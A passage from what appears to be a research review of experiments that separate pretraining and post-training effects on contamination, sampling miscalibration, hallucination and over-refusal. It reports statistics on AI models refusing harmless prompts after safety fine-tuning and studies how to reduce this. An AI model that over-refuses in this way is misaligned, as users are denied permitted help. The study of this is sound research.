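Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such data can matter. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model was fine-tuned on the same multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, both gaps shrank to about half a point. The older models gained much more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks.

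Giving every base model the same fine-tuning makes them easier to compare. But that fine-tuning is itself post-training, so it can't show how a model behaved before it saw any instructions. To test that, researchers need a copy of the model saved before mid-training, or a model trained on a corpus without instruction data.

The grading method can also bias a comparison between the stages. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), training on a single example per task raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 27% to 97%, and the share that exactly matched the reference from 12.78% to 43%. If both figures cover the same questions and only well-formatted answers could match, then about 47% of the well-formatted answers were correct before training and 44% after. The model had apparently learned how to present its answers, so treating the rise in exact matches as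 new knowledge would be a mistake.

Length causes similar trouble, because a longer response has more room for false claims and the extra words change its average token probability. Researchers can ask for short answers and score only the words that contain the answer. They should also check the grader against human judgments at every stage, since a grader that makes more mistakes on one stage's responses creates a false difference between stages. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) did a similar check, comparing their refusal count, which relied on matching stock phrases, with a separate classifier. The two methods agreed on 97–99% of responses, and the rate of false alarms was nearly the same for the two models they most wanted to compare.

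### Matched pairs and identical prompts

A matched pair gives the combined effect of everything that happened between the base model and the assistant. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a task in which the model doesn't need to recall any facts. They told models to choose between options at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. They scored the replies by their distance from the target:

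distance = ½ · Σ |share of replies − target share|, summed over the options

A model that always answers A in this example scores ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and a perfect match scores 0. The average distance over five targets rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.34 in the instruction-tuned version, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The model concentrates its probability on one answer when it should spread it out, which resembles overconfidence but isn't a hallucination. The models also seem to keep the relevant knowledge. GPT-4o had an average distance of 0.52 when it answered one request at a time, but only 0.03 when it listed a set of answers in a single reply.

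In the main comparison, the base models got three worked examples and the instruction-tuned models got none, so Jang and colleagues retested the Qwen pair with the examples given to both models. The distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459, about three quarters of the original increase. Most of the effect therefore comes from the weights, and the prompt may account for much of the rest.

They also created models partway between the two, and slightly beyond the tuned one, by scaling the change in weights:

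weights = base + α · (tuned − base)

With the same prompt throughout, the distance for Qwen was 0.291 at α = 0.5, 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25. Scaling up the tuning update made the failure worse, which is hard to attribute to the prompt. However, the update contains everything the model learned in post-training, so scaling all of it can't show which part is responsible.

### Comparing every stage

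Saved models from each stage narrow down when a failure appears. Jang and colleagues tested the four public versions of OLMo 2 7B.

| Stage | Average distance from the target | Change from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | – |
| SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| RLVR | 0.442 | +0.031 |

Every stage made the failure worse, so it doesn't come from reinforcement learning or preference optimization alone. But Jang and colleagues note that the stages are "cumulative rather than factorial", so the 0.090 is the effect of DPO on a model that has already had SFT. The same DPO data might have had a much larger or smaller effect if applied directly to the base model. The researchers got the same order with a second random seed, but that seed only controlled how they sampled the replies. They tested one training run, and another might have given different increases.

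Measuring over-refusal after each training stage can reveal changes that a matched pair would miss. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a Hausa model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after SFT. DPO then lowered the rate to 11.0%, close to that of the base model, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. Comparing only the base and final models would have suggested that post-training hardly affected over-refusal, although SFT had sharply increased it and DPO had mostly reversed the increase.

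Zahraei and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Olmo 3, where refusals of sensitive questions rose during DPO and RLVR. A stage's effect therefore depends on the data developers use in it and is hard to predict from the stage's name. The choice of base model also matters. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), base models refused almost nothing and instruction tuning raised over-refusal, whereas Kissane and colleagues had found base models that refused about half of harmful requests.

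### Removing one ingredient

To find which part of a stage causes a failure, researchers can repeat the stage without the suspected part. Kaplan and colleagues did this by removing unknown facts, and Shi and colleagues did the reverse by adding unanswerable problems. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tested safety training without harmless requests. With only refusals in the SFT data, three of five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

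Adding harmless examples prevented this collapse, but the results also depended on when training stopped. One of the models, ALLaM, refused 28.1% of harmless prompts when 70% of its examples were harmless, and 17.7% when 95% were. With the 70% mix, its rate was 39.9% at an early checkpoint and 19.5% at a later one, a bigger difference than the one between the two mixes. The researchers hadn't fully equalized the length of training across mixes, so some of the apparent effect of a mix could come from how long the model trained.

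A fair test of one kind of post-training data replaces it with neutral examples and compares the models after the same number of steps. The comparison shows whether that data matters in that recipe and on that base model, but not whether a different base model would have reacted the same way.

Researchers can also remove material from pretraining. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to add or delete documents about a chosen fact and then continue the experiment through the intermediate stages of training. Adding documents usually helped models learn the fact and deleting them usually hindered learning, but neither worked every time. Researchers who need a model to know one fact but not another should therefore test its knowledge of both before post-training begins.

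### More pretraining as a control

A model might change after post-training simply because it has had more training of any kind. To control for this, researchers can take a copy of the base model and continue pretraining it on ordinary text instead of post-training it.

Jang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder to test whether more training alone causes the failure. Its developers started from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions. Qwen2.5-Coder's average distance from the target was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's was 0.540. More training alone therefore doesn't cause the failure.

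The control is useful but only loosely matched to post-training. Coder's extra training was probably far longer than Qwen's post-training, and code differs from conversation in more ways than lacking instructions. A closer control would train a model on ordinary text, with the same number of tokens and learning rate as the post-training.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro studied how the end of pretraining affects later stages, and matched the amount of text more closely. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data.

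After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests at almost the same rate. DPO then lowered that rate by 32.2 points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also lowered the rate, by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. Testing the copies only straight after SFT would not have revealed this influence of pretraining.

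The other sources gave weaker or less consistent protection, so the protection didn't come just from adding more text. The order of the text also mattered. The researchers trained two copies on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, and the copy trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points of refusal during DPO, while the other lost about 36.

The safety copy also refused more harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench than the web copy did. Its protection shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of pretraining, from 9.1 points at about 1% to roughly half a point at about 0.01%. A short addition like this might therefore do very little in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

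All six copies had refusals in their SFT data, so the experiment can't show how the same pretraining would affect a model whose post-training contained no refusals. The copies also came from one original pretraining run, and the three random seeds used for the main results varied only the later training.

### Varying both stages

The strongest design trains a model for every combination of several pretraining corpora and several post-training recipes. In a simple invented example, there are two corpora and two recipes, and only one of each includes refusals. The table gives the over-refusal rate for each combination.

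| | No refusals in post-training | Refusals in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals in pretraining | 1% | 10% |
| Refusals in pretraining | 3% | 24% |

Post-training refusals add 9 points with the plain corpus and 21 with the corpus that contains refusals. The difference between those effects is the interaction:

interaction = (24 − 3) − (10 − 1) = 12 points

The rate rises by 23 points, from 1% to 24%. If a researcher adds the pretraining refusals first, they account for 2 of those points and the post-training refusals account for the other 21, or 91%. If the researcher adds the post-training refusals first, they account for only 9 points, or 39%. Averaging the two orders gives post-training 65%, but neither stage has a fixed share, because the result depends on how the researcher chooses to divide the interaction between them.

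Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale. Refusals in pretraining alone triple the rate, and refusals in post-training alone multiply it by ten. If these factors multiplied, the rate with both would be 30%, so 24% is slightly less than expected on a multiplicative scale. It is therefore best to report all four rates. Developers can also use them to see how far the rate would fall after a particular change. Removing refusals from post-training would lower it from 24% to 3%, and removing them from pretraining would lower it to 10%.

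Each combination needs repeated training runs with different random seeds. If the over-refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, one independent run per combination gives the interaction a standard error of √(4 × 4²) = 8 points, so an estimate of 12 points could easily be chance. Four independent runs per combination reduce the standard error to 4 points. The repeats have to include pretraining, because assistants made from the same base model share any random variation from its pretraining.

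*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026), an experiment on test questions that leak into pretraining data, comes close to this design. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued the pretraining of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens, making a clean and a contaminated version of each. For the contaminated versions, they put five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming test, in the first 2 billion tokens. They then tested each version with no post-training, after SFT, and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The post-training data contained no leaked questions.

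Scores jumped when the contaminated models were trained on the test questions, but their advantage over the clean models had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining. It came back after post-training, which exposed a difference that pretraining had left. With one exception, the contaminated models scored more than 2 points above the clean ones after either post-training method, and the gap reached about 4 points in the smallest model.

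The effect of contamination also depended on the post-training method. After SFT, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on similar tests that hadn't leaked. Using only one method might have led the researchers to the wrong general conclusion about what contamination does.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculated error margins from the number of test questions, without including differences between training runs. By their formula, if two models each get half of GSM8K's 1,319 questions right, the margin on the difference between them is about ±3.8 points, so a single gap of 2 points is within it. The similar pattern across models and tests is better evidence than any one gap, but repeated training runs would be better evidence than either.

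The result suggests that even if two base models make equally few errors, their pretraining may have left differences that cause errors later. The experiment measured contamination rather than hallucination, so it doesn't show that hallucination works this way.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. They fine-tuned two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three random seeds, which made 12 models. If the biases come from pretraining, they should be similar across models with the same base, and if they come from the instruction data, they should be similar across models fine-tuned on the same dataset.

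Across 32 biases, the models grouped more clearly by base model than by dataset. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and about 0 means no separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. The researchers conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

The design supports a narrower conclusion, because comparing two instruction datasets measures the effect of their differences but can't measure any effect they share. Both base models had almost no tendency to call a valid argument valid because its conclusion was believable, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their original fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Swapping the datasets mostly left the direction of each bias unchanged. So the bias appeared in post-training, but the base model largely determined its direction. This is closer to an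 interaction between the two stages than to an effect of pretraining alone.

The base models also differed in size and architecture, so the effect of the base model may not come from its corpus. Isolating the effect of the corpus requires training otherwise identical models from scratch, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used existing pretraining runs to build 150 models from 25 pretraining corpora, with three pretraining seeds per corpus and two post-training seeds per base model.

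### A decisive experiment on hallucination

An experiment could separate the two stages by controlling which facts a model learns before post-training. Researchers could invent 10,000 people and put half on a red list and half on a blue list. They would then build two pretraining corpora from the same ordinary text, with no instructions or chatbot output, and mention every invented person equally often in both. The red corpus would also include each red person's birthday about 50 times, in varied wording, and the blue corpus would do the same for the blue people. Models trained on either corpus would learn all the names, but only the birthdays from that corpus's list.

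Every base model would first learn to answer questions from a passage, or to reply "I don't know" when the passage lacks the answer. This would teach the format without teaching new facts to recall. The researchers would test the models before and after this step, then give a copy of each model one of seven kinds of further training:

- ordinary text only, as a control;
- SFT on red birthdays, or on blue birthdays;
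- each of those two, followed by reinforcement learning that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else;
- each of those two, followed by reinforcement learning that also takes away 3 points for a wrong answer.

All seven would include some passage questions so that the models keep the format. The control would have as many tokens as the SFT, and the reinforcement learning would use equal numbers of red and blue people. The test would cover only people whose birthdays never appeared in post-training.

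Four pretraining seeds for each of the two corpora would produce eight base models. Running each of the seven kinds of post-training on every base model with two seeds would produce 112 final models.

Using two colours separates the effect of unknown facts from the other effects of fine-tuning. The facts in the red SFT data appear in the red pretraining corpus but not in the blue one. Researchers would subtract the error rate when the corpus and SFT data match in colour from the rate when they differ, averaging each rate over both colours. If red birthdays were easier to learn, both averages would shift equally, so the difference wouldn't change.

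For every test birthday, the researchers would record whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained, and the probability it gave its answer. They would also test whether it could pick the right date from four options, since a model that can do this hasn't entirely lost the fact. Dates are short and easy to grade, which avoids most of the problems with length and format.

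| View | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination begins in pretraining | Control models guess birthdays that their corpus omitted | They abstain on these, and guessing appears only after SFT or reinforcement learning |
| Fine-tuning on unknown facts creates errors | More errors about known birthdays when the colours differ | The same errors whether or not the colours match |
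| Reinforcement learning creates errors | Rewarding only right answers reduces abstention and adds wrong answers | No more wrong answers than after SFT alone |
| Post-training changes confidence more than knowledge | Mostly the same wrong answers as the control, with higher probabilities | Many new errors, including dates the model can no longer pick from four options |
| Post-training reduces hallucination | With the penalty, fewer wrong answers than the control and few right answers lost | Right answers fall as much as wrong ones |

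Several of these predictions could be correct at once, and the experiment would then show how large each effect is and whether it depends on what the model learned in pretraining. It wouldn't test whether models memorize falsehoods from their own reasoning, because recalling a birthday takes little reasoning. Testing that would require longer questions and, as in the study by Atmakuru and Goyal, a control using false statements from questions kept out of training.

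Pretraining would take the most compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running several unrelated experiments within a single pretraining run, and reports that this had little effect on how the model trained. The paper also reports using an automatic control that adjusts how often the model sees a fact until the model has learned it. This would help ensure that the model really knows the "known" birthdays. Several projects could share the compute for a run, but each project would still need several pretraining seeds.

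### A decisive experiment on over-refusal

Maini and colleagues included safety examples in all their instruction tuning, so their results don't show what refusals in pretraining would do alone. A complete experiment would need three corpora:

- a plain corpus with no conversations between users and assistants;
- a helpful corpus, which adds conversations in which an assistant answers harmless requests;
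- a refusing corpus, which adds the same number of conversations and tokens but has the assistant decline harmful requests in half of them.

The helpful corpus is necessary because any assistant text might make a model refuse more, perhaps by leading it to recognise the role of a cautious assistant. If the refusing corpus has a larger effect than the helpful one, the refusals themselves are probably responsible. The added text should appear throughout pretraining and make up at least 1% of it, because the effect faded quickly at smaller doses in the study by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro.

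Models pretrained on each corpus would go through one of three SFT recipes of equal length. The first would contain only helpful answers to ordinary requests. The second would replace a tenth of these with refusals of harmful requests. The third would contain the same refusals and replace another tenth with helpful answers to harmless requests that sound harmful. All the models would then go through the same DPO on general preferences, with tests before and after it, because differences caused by pretraining may not appear until after DPO.

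Four pretraining seeds for each corpus would give 12 base models. Post-training each base model with three recipes and two seeds per recipe would give 72 models, each tested after SFT and again after DPO.

The main measure would be the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that a model refuses. The researchers would write these requests for the experiment, so that no model could have seen them in training. They would also test ordinary requests, to detect general unhelpfulness, and harmful ones, to check that the model still refuses when it should. People who don't know which model wrote each response would sort a sample of the responses into refusals, abstentions and failed attempts. The sorting matters most for the base models, whose failures to answer can look like refusals.

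If safety training creates over-refusal, models with only helpful SFT should rarely over-refuse, whatever their corpus. Adding refusals to SFT should then raise the rate by a similar amount for all three corpora. The recipe with harmless look-alikes should undo much of the increase.

If models learn to over-refuse in pretraining, the base models from the refusing corpus should refuse more harmless requests than the other base models, and some of that difference should remain after helpful SFT. If the difference disappears after SFT and doesn't return after DPO, pretraining may have taught the models to over-refuse, but it wouldn't explain over-refusal in finished assistants.

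Over-refusal rates could also be low when only one stage contains refusals and much higher when both do, as in the invented table. In that case, a developer could reduce over-refusal by changing either stage. Changing post-training would usually be cheaper, but the better choice would be whichever change keeps more refusals of harmful requests.
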